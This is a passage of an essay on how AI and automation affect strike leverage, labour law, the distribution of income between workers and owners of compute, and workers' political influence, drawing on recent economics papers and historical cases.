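Software could do only part of the work of the graduate workers who went on strike at Boston University in March 2024, many of whom taught or marked assignments. The dean of arts and sciences sent faculty a list of ways to cope, which included using generative AI tools to give feedback on assignments or facilitate discussion of readings. After an outcry, the university said it did not believe AI could replace its graduate teaching assistants. The strike lasted nearly seven months and ended with a contract that raised the minimum stipend for doctoral students to $45,000.

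The university could also merge classes and ask professors to do more of the teaching, so it would be a mistake to attribute the length of that strike to AI. But the suggestion shows how even a poor substitute can matter in a strike. If AI feedback preserved even 30 per cent of the value of the missing work at almost no cost, the employer would be in the same position as the firm in the wage example whose machine costs 70 a day, where the wage falls from 60 to 45.

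### Contract terms on automation

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts did much better than Hyundai's union at limiting machines. Around 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike on 1 October 2024, closing ports from Maine to Texas. They went back after three days with an offer of pay rises of about 62 per cent over six years, and the two sides spent the following months negotiating over automation. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 kept a ban on fully automated equipment, which works without human interaction. Ports may add semi-automated cranes but must add a job for each one.

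The dockworkers were in a stronger position than the workers at Hyundai. A port operator can't move a harbour to another country, and a closed port soon holds up many other businesses, which then press for a settlement. The dockworkers were also defending a ban already in their contract, while Hyundai's union was asking for new protection.

Dockworkers have also agreed to mechanisation in return for payment. Gantt, a law student writing for the labour-law site OnLabor, mentions the Modernization and Mechanization Agreement of the 1960s, which gave longshoremen job security as ports mechanised. Under this West Coast agreement, employers paid into a fund for guaranteed earnings and early retirement, and the union gave up work rules that had slowed mechanisation. The employers paid because the union could otherwise have delayed the machines.

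The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA began a strike against video game companies in July 2024, largely over AI. The contract that members ratified a year later lets performers suspend their consent during a strike to the use of their digital replicas, AI-generated copies of their voice or likeness, to create new material. Without such a term, a company could in principle use a striking actor's replica to get through the strike.

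In May 2025, during that strike, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces American labour law, over an AI-generated voice for Darth Vader in the game *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the original actor, had agreed to the use of his voice, but the union argued that the company should have bargained before replacing performers' work. One person's consent can therefore undermine a group of workers, as crossing a picket line can.

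### What US law allows

American law protects the right to strike, but how well it protects a striker's job depends on the reason for the strike. An employer may permanently replace "economic strikers", who strike for better pay or conditions, but not workers who strike because it has broken labour law. The Supreme Court affirmed the employer's right to replace economic strikers in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co.* (1938), on the ground that an employer must be able to protect and continue the business. An employer still can't discriminate when it takes strikers back, for instance by refusing only the most active organisers.

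In *NLRB v. Fleetwood Trailer Co.* (1967), the Court held that an employer who refuses to reinstate strikers must show "legitimate and substantial business justifications". Hiring permanent replacements can be one. The Court mentioned a second possible justification, that the employer had eliminated the job for reasons unrelated to the dispute, such as a need to improve efficiency, but it did not need to decide the point. Lower courts have since accepted some refusals to rehire on economic grounds.

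However, an employer may not replace strikers as a cover for an "independent unlawful purpose", such as breaking the union. According to Gantt, the federal appeals court in *New England Health Care Employees Union v. NLRB* treated an employer's secret hiring of permanent replacements as evidence of such a purpose.

According to Gantt, none of these cases directly decides whether an employer may permanently automate the jobs of economic strikers. Gantt proposes a presumption that doing so during a strike is unlawful retaliation, reasoning that if an employer starts to automate only after workers walk out, the strike probably influenced the decision. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had already automated much of the work, or that the technology improved enough during the strike to make automation cheaper than hiring people.

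The proposal is harder to apply when an employer says that the strike itself made automation worthwhile by showing how costly human workers could be. Gantt would require specific evidence of how the strike raised costs and why automation is now more efficient than it was before. This requirement seems necessary, because otherwise employers could use almost any strike to justify replacing the strikers. But it's also the weakest part of the proposal, because a strike does make human labour more expensive, and a company could often document that honestly. The Board would then have to decide whether avoiding future strikes is an ordinary business reason or illegal retaliation.

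Permanent automation leaves strikers with less chance of being recalled than permanent replacement does, a difference Gantt's post doesn't discuss. Under *Laidlaw*, a 1968 Board decision, economic strikers who offer to return keep a right to be recalled when a suitable job opens. A human replacement may create a vacancy by resigning or retiring, but there is no vacancy when a machine has taken over the job.

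The presumption would do less for workers during the strike. A firm could use AI temporarily and take everyone back at the end, and the strike would still have cost it much less. Gantt's rule also applies to automation that begins after a walkout, so a well-advised employer would prepare the machines beforehand. The rule would therefore protect workers better against a sudden decision to punish them than against a company that had planned for a strike.

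### South Korea's stronger protection

South Korean law gives strikers more protection than American law does against other people taking their jobs. While a lawful strike lasts, an employer generally can't hire outsiders to do the strikers' work or contract it out, although it can use its existing staff. This is part of why Hyundai lost so much production in short stoppages. An American employer facing an economic strike could advertise for permanent replacements, though it would struggle to find tens of thousands of trained car workers.

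The Korean ban covers substitute workers but doesn't require an employer to switch off machines that are already running, so it gave Samsung's strikers no way to stop automated production. As factories automate, a law against replacement workers does less to keep strikes effective, and the rules on when an employer may introduce machines become more important. Korea has started to move towards such rules. Darth Sahara notes that, under a law that took effect in 2026, company decisions that could substantially change working conditions may become a subject of collective bargaining.

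### Do strikes speed up automation?

Employers sometimes reply that strikes over machines defeat themselves, because each strike gives them another reason to buy machines. The best-known historical case is the self-acting mule. Early mules, which were machines for spinning cotton, needed a skilled man to control part of each cycle by hand. These spinners were well paid, well organised and willing to strike. During a dispute in the mid-1820s, mill owners near Manchester asked the engineer Richard Roberts to design a mule that worked automatically. He patented one in 1825 and an improved version in 1830. Ure (1835), in *The Philosophy of Manufactures*, praised the self-acting mule as a means of restoring order among the workers.

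This is good evidence that a strike can lead to an invention, but much weaker evidence that the invention defeats the workers. The self-acting mule spread gradually, and hand-operated mules survived for decades in the spinning of fine yarn. Lazonick (1979), in *Industrial relations and technical change*, showed that the men who minded the new machines kept much of their old position. They continued to supervise their own assistants and built some of the strongest unions in Victorian Britain. The machine had made part of their skill unnecessary, but mills still relied on them to keep production going.

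American farming provides a better test of what happens when employers suddenly lose workers. In December 1964 the US government ended the bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican workers for seasonal farm jobs. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on these workers with states that had not. Farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers than in the others. Tomato growers in California quickly adopted a mechanical harvester that engineers had already developed, while growers of some crops without a suitable machine produced less. A permanent loss of workers differs from a strike, but the result suggests that withholding labour is most likely to speed up automation when a usable machine already exists.

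The wage example gives a rough idea of how much strikes might speed up automation. At a wage of 60, the firm would install a machine permanently once it cost less than 60 a day. Suppose the firm expects 20 strike days in every 250. With workers, it earns 40 on each of the other 230 days, or 9,200 in total. A machine running all 250 days would earn the firm the same amount if it cost about 63 a day. If the machine's cost were falling by 20 per cent a year, it would reach 63 about three months before it reached 60. Strikes would bring automation forward in this case, but the falling price of machines would matter far more.

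That calculation leaves out the effect on invention, which was the important one in Manchester, and the possibility that a union's reputation for striking influences where a company builds its next plant. There's no direct evidence that avoiding the Korean union was one of Hyundai's reasons for starting Atlas in Georgia. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *이미 짐 나르는 테슬라 옵티머스, 현대차 공장 문턱도 못 넘은 아틀라스* (2026) contrasts Hyundai with Tesla, which has no company-wide union and can introduce humanoids without negotiating. The article also reports that Mercedes-Benz is testing humanoids in Hungary without significant union obstacles, so strong unions don't always resist them.

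As the wage example showed, the option to buy a machine can lower pay even if the firm never buys one. A union that gave up strikes to avoid provoking automation would accept lower wages now, and its members might still lose their jobs when machines became cheap enough.

### What still makes a strike costly

A strike can remain powerful after most of a workplace has been automated if the remaining workers do a bottleneck task, meaning one that production requires and machines cannot yet do. Suppose machines take over 90 of the 100 jobs at the firm in the example, at 30 a day each, and nothing runs without the other ten workers. Output is still 10,000 a day. Subtracting 2,700 for the machines and 200 for the ten workers' combined fallback leaves a surplus of 7,100. If the firm and the workers split this equally, each worker earns the fallback of 20 plus 355, or 375 a day, which is more than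 six times the old wage.

The other 90 workers get nothing from this, and total pay falls from 6,000 to 3,750 a day. The high wage also gives the firm a strong reason to automate the last task or train more people to do it. In the United States, the firm could also look for permanent replacements, so the Mackay rule may matter most to small groups of workers with rare skills.

Slow installation helps a larger group of workers, but only for a while. If a machine costing 30 a day can do the whole job and the firm can switch it on at once, the wage is 25. If installation takes 100 days of a 250-day contract, the firm's fallback averages 42 a day instead of 70, and the wage is 39. With a delay of 200 days, the wage is 53. This assumes that workers could stay out for the whole contract, which few could afford, but it shows why installation time matters as well as the machine's price.

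Humanoid robots still start with only part of a car worker's job. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a Figure 02 humanoid that worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months and handled 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. Atlas will start with parts sequencing, and Hyundai expects it to assemble components two years later. Software can spread much faster. A professor can start using an AI tool to comment on essays the same afternoon they get it. Office workers may therefore have less time than factory workers between the arrival of the first usable substitute and the point when their employer can outlast a strike.

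An employer can also remove the delay by installing machines before a contract expires, so unions have good reason to bargain over them early. Hyundai's workers stopped work before any Atlas robot could replace them. The stoppages cost the company heavily, but the workers settled mainly for money. The dockworkers used a similar opportunity to keep a ban on full automation. That ban expires with their contract in September 2030, and they will have to bargain for it again at a time when ports may be able to buy more capable machines.

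## Who receives the income when machines do the work

When a machine replaces a worker, the money that used to pay the wage may go to the firm's shareholders, the maker of the machine, the owner of the data centre that runs it, or customers who pay lower prices. Across a whole economy, the split depends mainly on which inputs are scarce and who owns them.

### Physical capital, people and software

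Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model this split. In their model all production needs both physical action and thinking. Physical capital, which includes equipment, buildings, robots and compute, performs the actions. People or AI software supply the thinking that directs it:

output = F(K, G(H, AI))

In the production function F(K, G(H, AI)), K is physical capital, H is human thinking and AI is thinking done by software. G adds the two kinds of thinking together, and F combines the total with physical capital. The two inputs to F are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. A second truck is little use to a firm with one driver. When inputs are complements, the scarcer one earns most of the income.

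| Case | What people do | Where income goes in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | All thinking still needs people | Physical capital and people share it; AI software's share tends to zero |
| Partial automation | Some essential tasks still need people | The same, though AI software may earn a lot for longer on the way |
| Full automation | AI can do every essential task | Physical capital's share tends to one; the shares of people and AI software tend to zero |

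In the first two cases, software becomes plentiful while the number of people hardly changes, so people remain scarce and keep a large share of income. In the third, AI can replace human thinking entirely, so thinking becomes plentiful and output depends on how many chips and robots there are.

As a numerical example, suppose that physical capital (K) and total thinking (S) matter equally and are hard to substitute for each other. One version of the model's formula is then output = 200 × K × S/(K + S). People always supply one unit of thinking, AI thinking is a perfect substitute for it, and each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output.

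| | Physical capital | Total thinking | Output | Income of physical capital | Income of AI software | Income of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| AI adds thinking | 1 | 9 | 180 | 162 | 16 | 2 |
| Physical capital catches up | 9 | 9 | 900 | 450 | 400 | 50 |

If AI multiplies the supply of thinking by nine and nothing else changes, output less than doubles and people's pay falls from 50 to 2. If physical capital then catches up, pay recovers to 50, but that is less than 6 per cent of output. Labour's share falls in both cases and keeps falling as long as AI thinking grows.

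The prediction that software's share also tends to zero is less secure. In the last row, software earns 44 per cent of output. Growiec and colleagues expect physical capital to be the bottleneck because software can quickly spread to all the hardware available. But they assume that physical capital and thinking grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case their relative shares would stay constant. Software's share tends to zero only if thinking keeps outgrowing the hardware. Even then, they expect software's share to rise steeply for a time, especially if AI can operate much of the existing equipment.

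### Pay and the cost of copying a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion about labour by a different route. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. A worker is then worth the compute that they save:

wage = A × compute needed to copy the worker

output = A × (compute + all human work, measured in compute)

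A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. This extends to a whole economy the limit from the earlier wage example, where no worker could earn more than the cost of the replacement machine.

Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute. If the economy also has 100 units of machine compute, labour gets half of all income. With 900 units labour gets 10 per cent, and with 9,900 it gets 1 per cent. Wages are the same in all three cases, and all the growth in income goes to the owners of compute.

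People may keep doing some work because it isn't essential to growth and copying it would use too much compute. Restrepo suggests hospitality and live performance as examples. The cost of that compute still limits pay in these jobs, since firms would automate them if pay rose above it.

Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more compute this world would need. A human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and a 2023 estimate put the combined capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹. At the lower brain figure, 8 billion people are equivalent to 80,000 times that capacity, so compute would have to double about 16 times to match them, or about 23 times at the higher figure. Much less may be enough, because a machine needn't replicate a brain to do a person's job. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the operations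 a brain performs.

The formula for output also implies that a general strike would cost the owners of compute nothing. With 900 units of machine compute and 100 units of human work, a strike by everyone would reduce output by a tenth, but owners would save the same amount in wages. Today a general strike would stop most production, because it requires both people and machines. Restrepo ends the chapter by writing that if half of us stopped working now the economy would collapse, whereas under full automation "we would not be missed".

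Despite this, Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than they were before AI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn their old wages. If they had been earning less than that in the economy with AI, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen if competitive markets are already using everyone as productively as possible.

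This argument is about workers as a whole, so some could lose badly while others gain. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land and energy, it has to outbid the data centres for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of both, and that even if it didn't, the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would rise. But that sum could rise while wages fell, leaving workers who own no land or other scarce resources worse off.

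The path to full automation also affects how suddenly wages change. If a shortage of compute limits automation, wages adjust gradually. If compute is plentiful but algorithms aren't yet good enough, a group of workers' pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they could do.

### How bottleneck tasks protect labour's share

In both models, labour's share of income falls towards zero only if machines can do everything essential. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes that one assumption by dividing production into cognitive and physical work and supposing that an essential physical task can never be automated. The title refers to the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. Under the new assumption, labour's share tends to the weight of physical work in production, however much compute there is.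 If that weight is 0.2, workers keep 20 per cent of income permanently.

The assumption that physical bottlenecks will never be overcome is a strong one. Car makers are already putting humanoid robots into factories, which suggests that these bottlenecks are more likely to delay the fall in labour's share than to prevent it. The exact result also depends on a production formula that fixes the share of each kind of work in advance.

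The delay could still be long. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. However much one task speeds up, the tasks that remain slow still limit output, so growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects them to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

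The bottlenecks that protect labour's share therefore also hold back output. In the table above, people's share of income falls from half before AI to a small fraction at the end, while total income grows much larger. A society with strong bottlenecks would have less new income, but workers would earn a larger share of it, so there would be less need for redistribution.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same two possibilities. If strong bottlenecks remain, such as legal requirements for building factories, most of the gains may go to people whose abilities are still scarce. If general-purpose AI removes the bottlenecks, most of the gains could go to the owners of data-centre compute. This uncertainty is part of the background to the paper's proposal to give each citizen a key to some compute.

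Even with bottlenecks, the gains may go to a small group of workers, as in the earlier example of a strike at a mostly automated firm. In their partial-automation case, Growiec and colleagues assume that all labour moves to the tasks machines can't do, but a laid-off translator may not be able to retrain as a surgeon or an electrician. If the remaining task is easy to learn, though, displaced workers will crowd into it and hold its pay down.

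Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out how three groups would fare:

- Workers whom AI can replace, such as routine coders and customer service staff, see their wages fall in absolute terms as AI improves.
- Workers whom AI helps but can't replace, such as nurses and teachers, see their wages rise in line with the economy.
- Workers who are needed to build AI, such as machine learning engineers, see their wages rise faster than the economy.

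The gap between the replaceable workers and the AI builders depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many workers are in each group. But in this model firms make AI entirely from labour, with no chips or data centres, so workers get all the income by construction when AI production is competitive. The model is therefore useful for comparing workers with one another, but it can't show whether income would move from workers to the owners of compute.

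### Whether competition passes the gains to consumers

Benjamin Jones (2026) argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that automation could turn out well for workers because of falling prices as well as bottlenecks. If AI makes legal advice or software much cheaper, everyone who buys these things is better off, including people whose wages haven't risen.

Prices will fall only if AI companies can't keep the savings as profit. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, expect strong competition because training the world's best model is extremely expensive, but matching it several months later is much cheaper. By their account, OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million in late 2024. The smaller figure leaves out the research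 needed to find the cheaper method. Goldstein and Salib respond that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anybody can now copy the method.

Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario for 2045 in which the world economy has grown by 10 per cent a year to $672 trillion and four AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of it. Each company takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1 per cent as profit because competition is fierce. Their combined profit is $400 billion, or 0.06 per cent of world output. Goldstein and Salib suggest that wealth might then be more equally distributed than it is now.

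That last step doesn't follow from thin profits at AI companies. In the scenario, customers pay just enough to cover the models' energy and compute. Most of the $40 trillion in revenue would therefore go to compute and energy suppliers, roughly as Growiec and colleagues predict. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could gain market power and capture the surplus.

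If every layer of the supply chain is competitive, prices fall further, but the benefit to each person still depends on how much they can spend. When prices halve, someone with an income of 60 can buy twice as much, while someone who has lost their wage and has no other income still can't buy anything. Competition can prevent monopoly profits, but it doesn't give people who own no capital a share of the ordinary return on capital.

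Economists also disagree about how market power in AI would affect displaced workers. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, identify conditions for a "double harm", in which cheap AI first lowers displaced workers' real wages and a later rise in its price hurts them again. AI suppliers can charge for each use, for access, or both, so if a government caps one fee, the supplier will raise the other. In Jackson and Kanik's model, by contrast, a monopolist's high price slows automation, so the wages of replaceable workers fall less than under competition, though total output is lower.

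These results are compatible if timing explains the difference. An AI monopoly leaves more people in their jobs if it charges high prices from the start, but it does more damage if it sells cheaply until firms have reorganised around its product and then raises the price. Athey and Scott Morton also model AI as an import, so the supplier's profits leave the country and aren't available to compensate anyone there.

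### Which owners could keep earning more

An asset earns an economic rent when its owner receives more than was needed to bring it into use. High profits attract competitors, so a rent lasts only if others can't easily supply the same thing. Four groups of owners might earn lasting rents from AI.

If Goldstein and Salib are right that rivals catch up within months, AI developers have the weakest position. The developers' best chance of lasting rents is to make switching costly. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that customers who have adapted their data, workflows and staff skills to one company's products may find it expensive to leave, even when several good models are available.

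Data-centre owners can earn high returns while chips and grid connections are scarce, but competition should eventually reduce the return on each data centre as other investors build more. This is consistent with the prediction that physical capital will get nearly all income, because a vast stock of capital earning an ordinary return can account for almost all national income without any monopoly.

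Chip makers currently look better protected from competition than AI developers. Goldstein and Salib consider the markets for chips and cloud computing substantially more concentrated than the market for AI models, citing TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips, and ASML, which makes the lithography machines used to print them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, still has high profit margins, but AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take some of its business.

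**Owners of land and energy sources** may have the most durable position, because nobody can manufacture more land. Natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, according to work that Growiec and colleagues cite, and this share has been fairly flat. It might take a long time to rise. But if robots can build more robots and chips, the supply of sites and power could limit production. By the logic of the table, income would then move from the owners of machines to the owners of sites and power.

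On this evidence, chip makers seem most likely to earn large rents in the near term, and owners of land and energy in the very long term. These distinctions matter less when one company owns several parts of the supply chain. A firm that designs chips, runs data centres and sells AI models can give up its margin on one of them and recover it on another.

### Who owns these assets now

Marciniak describes advanced AI as increasingly concentrated in a few companies that each own several layers of the industry. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each combine some mix of cloud computing, AI models, data and access to users. The number of competing models can hide this concentration, since several may run on the same provider's cloud or the same supplier's chips. Companies rarely publish how many chips they own, so their exact shares of compute are hard to establish.

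Households own these companies mostly through shares, and very unequally. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, gives these figures for the United States:

| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
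| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | Well over 0.9 |

The Gini coefficient would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all the shares in equal amounts and everyone else owned none. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

If everyone held the same mix of assets and capital received all income, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell thinks even 0.75 is probably too low. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and ordinary houses can't be used to make chips, robots or energy. The companies likely to gain most from AI include young private firms, which small investors mostly can't buy into. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8 per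 cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

Inequality could also keep widening after automation is complete. Rich people tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. In the past, their saving partly limited inequality, because more machines per worker made labour scarcer, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Once machines can replace labour, more saving no longer has this effect. The forecast assumes that the rich will keep saving more and earning higher returns than others, but wealth is already unequal enough to matter even if they don't.

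For many countries, the more pressing problem may be that the machines' owners live abroad. Growiec and colleagues note that when foreigners own the capital, its income leaves the country. This can make incomes inside the country more equal, but only by making the country poorer.

### A smaller share of a larger total

A falling labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. In an economy with an output of 100, a group of people might earn half of all wages and 2 per cent of all capital income. Automation then reduces the labour share from 60 per cent to 20 per cent.

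| | Wages in the economy | Capital income | Group's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 100, labour share 60% | 60 | 40 | 30 + 0.8 = 30.8 |
| Output 200, labour share 20% | 40 | 160 | 20 + 3.2 = 23.2 |
| Output 400, labour share 20% | 80 | 320 | 40 + 6.4 = 46.4 |

If the group's share of the economy's income falls from 30.8 to 11.6 per cent, its income falls by a quarter when output doubles and rises by half when output quadruples. The group breaks even when output reaches about 2.66 times its original level.

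In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) use the same arithmetic to explain how wages can rise while the labour share falls. The average wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so it rises whenever automation raises output per hour by a larger factor than it cuts the share. In the table, the labour share falls to a third of its old level, so total wages rise only if output more than triples.

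Autor and Kausik estimate that workers have gained from this trade-off. They find that a 1 per cent fall in the US labour share, for example from 60 to 59.4 per cent of income, raises wages by 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. They also conclude that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied.

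These estimates are weak grounds for optimism about full automation. The US labour share fell by only about 0.1 per cent a year over the period, which gives little information about a fall from 60 to 20 per cent. In Autor and Kausik's theory, wages peak at a certain labour share, and automation that pushes the share below that point reduces wages. They also assume competitive markets, and warn that wages would fall directly if the labour share were dropping because companies had gained market power.

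Their result also depends on the unit in which they measure capital. Their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked. The US estimate implies roughly $180 of capital per hour, which has a logarithm of about 5.2. Measured in thousands of dollars, the same amount is 0.18, which has a logarithm of about −1.7. If the other values stay the same, the formula then implies that a falling labour share lowers wages. The choice of unit shouldn't affect the answer, so the 2.4 and 16 per cent figures deserve little weight. The simpler point, that wages can rise as the labour share falls, doesn't depend on them.

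Owning more capital would make the group less dependent on very fast growth. If it received 8.3 per cent of capital income instead of 2 per cent, its total income would be 33.3 both before and after output doubled. Ownership matters even more as the labour share approaches zero. A group with no wages and 2 per cent of capital income would need output of 1,540, more than 15 times the original level, to get back to an income of 30.8.

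## Whether political influence survives when labour is not needed

People who own little capital could still receive part of the income from machines if they had enough political influence to make the government tax and redistribute it. Nearly all adults in a democracy can vote, whether or not they have a job. But several writers on AI argue that governments grant votes and welfare partly because they need people's work, and that neither would be secure if that need disappeared.

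### What governments have needed people for

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in detail. In outline, it goes:

1. Governments have depended on their people for labour, taxes and military service.
2. This gave rulers reasons to make concessions. A government that needed skilled workers had reason to build schools, and one that needed a motivated army had reason to extend political rights.
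3. AI and robots could do the work, produce the taxable profits and fight.
4. Concessions would then bring the government less in return, and taking them back would cost it less. They could wither even if elections continued.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the control people exercise deliberately, for example by voting, from the influence they have because institutions can't run without them. They think the second kind may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has yet been without it. In this account, people can lose influence without anyone plotting a takeover. Firms and government agencies replace people because their rivals are doing so, and companies that grow rich from automation can spend some of the money to influence policy.

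As in the wage example, automation improves one side's fallback, here by letting the government do more without its people's cooperation. A general strike today would soon cut tax revenue, but in Restrepo's fully automated economy it would cost the owners of compute and the government that taxes them nothing.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those institutions' hold on power. After full automation, for example, many parents may still want human teachers for their children, but the government will have less reason to pay for schools if the pupils will never earn a taxable wage.

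Taxes on companies provided only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a large rise in that share. People without wages would still pay sales taxes, but if they lived on government payments, those taxes would only return some of the government's own money.

Paying everyone an income would make up for lost wages but could make the political problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the government, which used to depend on its citizens, would then have economic leverage over them. They describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little say, and a more extreme one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy and many can't afford basic necessities.

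Both works accept that factors other than incentives matter. Drago and Laine also credit Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth for the better treatment of ordinary people over the past few centuries. They expect AI to add to wealth and to affect ideas in complicated ways, so full automation would remove one of the three causes, the incentives. The argument also assumes continued technical progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds to be a general assumption of gradual disempowerment scenarios. If progress stopped while some bottleneck tasks remained, governments would still need at least the people who do them.

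### Soldiers, police and guards

A government that could do without workers and taxpayers might still need people to enforce its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this need restrains it. The government can't badly mistreat the groups its soldiers and police come from, because those soldiers and police could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse particular orders.

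In early 1917, strikes and bread protests filled the streets of Petrograd, then the Russian capital. Troops fired on the crowds at first, but then regiment after regiment mutinied. The mutiny brought down the government, and the tsar abdicated within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. The leadership replaced him, and the army cleared the streets anyway, killing at least several hundred people. One officer's refusal, like one worker's departure, made little difference compared with the mutiny of a whole garrison.

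Employers have also needed people to guard their sites during labour disputes. During the 1892 dispute at Carnegie Steel's Homestead works in Pennsylvania, the company sent about 300 agents from the Pinkerton detective agency to take control of the mill. Workers and townspeople forced them to surrender, and the company got its mill back only after the governor sent thousands of militiamen. A company whose machines could guard the site would not have needed the agents or the militia.

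In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) argues that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, which limits a commander's ability to commit atrocities or stage a coup. Soldiers did fire on civilians in Beijing in 1989, so this may be too optimistic. Still, the risk of a mutiny can deter even a commander who doesn't expect one, and a fully automated force would remove that risk. Fisher makes a similar point about civilian institutions, where employees can refuse unethical tasks or tell the public about them.

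Autonomous weapons would greatly reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A remotely piloted drone still has a pilot who can refuse to fire. If drones and robots choose and attack targets by themselves, the ruler needs only the people who command, program and repair them. It is much easier to find 100 loyal technicians and pay them well than to keep 100,000 soldiers loyal. Those technicians would have a lot of bargaining power, like the last ten workers at the mostly automated firm, but they might use it only for their own benefit.

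AI could also help a government stop a protest before it grew large enough to test anyone's loyalty. Cameras, phones and online messages already produce far more information than human police can review. Kulveit and colleagues expect advanced systems to predict unrest and shut it down early, which would weaken the threat of revolt even in a country that kept a human army.

New weapons don't always favour rulers, however. Drago and Laine recount an example from work by MacInnes and colleagues on technology and competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite of chariot-riding warriors. Iron was plentiful enough to equip large infantry armies, and power spread more widely. Cheap drones might likewise help rebels fight an established army. They could help much less if the best systems need large amounts of compute, because a government could keep those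 systems from rebels more easily than it could simple drones.

The effect on coups is also uncertain. Drago and Laine note that fewer people would have to go along with a military action, but that software could restrict who may give which orders. Engineers might also design machines to reject unlawful commands. But whoever controls the software could remove such a rule from every machine at once, whereas no government can quickly change the consciences of a whole army. Fisher therefore wants legislatures and courts to have capable AI of their own to check how the executive uses its machines.

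### Workers and the spread of democracy

If governments made concessions because they needed labour, democracy should have advanced furthest where workers could do the most damage by stopping work. The sociologist Adaner Usmani tested this with data on dozens of countries over much of the modern period, in a 2018 article summarised in Marxist Sociology Blog's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019). Usmani measured workers' capacity to disrupt the economy by the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. Other things being equal, countries tended to become more democratic as that share grew. Strong landlords were one of the main obstacles to democracy.

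*Industrialization and Democracy* (2021) uses a narrower measure, manufacturing employment, for 145 countries from 1845 to 2015. All the highly developed countries of the West and East Asia became democratic when about a quarter of their workforce was in manufacturing. Almost no other country has reached that level without eventually becoming a well-functioning democracy, though industrial Czechoslovakia and East Germany took a long time to do so. The relationship holds after controls for income, inequality, fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes over time. Manufacturing employment was also associated with the survival of democracy.

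Protest movements provide a more direct test, because researchers can see who took part. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig classified the major mass movements against governments from 1900 to 2006 by the group that dominated them (*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, 2019). Movements led by industrial workers were the most likely to bring democracy, while peasant movements rarely did. The abstract of their journal article, *Who Revolts?* (2019), calls the result for industrial workers very robust and the evidence for the middle classes mixed.

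The three studies agree, but none isolates the effect of labour being needed. Factory workers were also concentrated in large workplaces, where they could organise, and Dahlum and colleagues stress their unions, international networks and political parties. Workers may also have been more willing to join movements against governments that were already weak, which would make their protests look more effective than they were.

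The failure of the peasant movements is a problem for any simple version of the argument, since few people are needed more than those who grow the food, and their employers needed them too. According to *Landowners and Democracy*, the most robust finding in research on the subject is widely regarded to be that powerful landowners who depend on labour are bad for democracy. Usmani argues that this is because such landlords often kept their workers through coercion, which democracy threatened. An employer who badly needs workers can respond by raising their pay or by taking away their freedom to leave.

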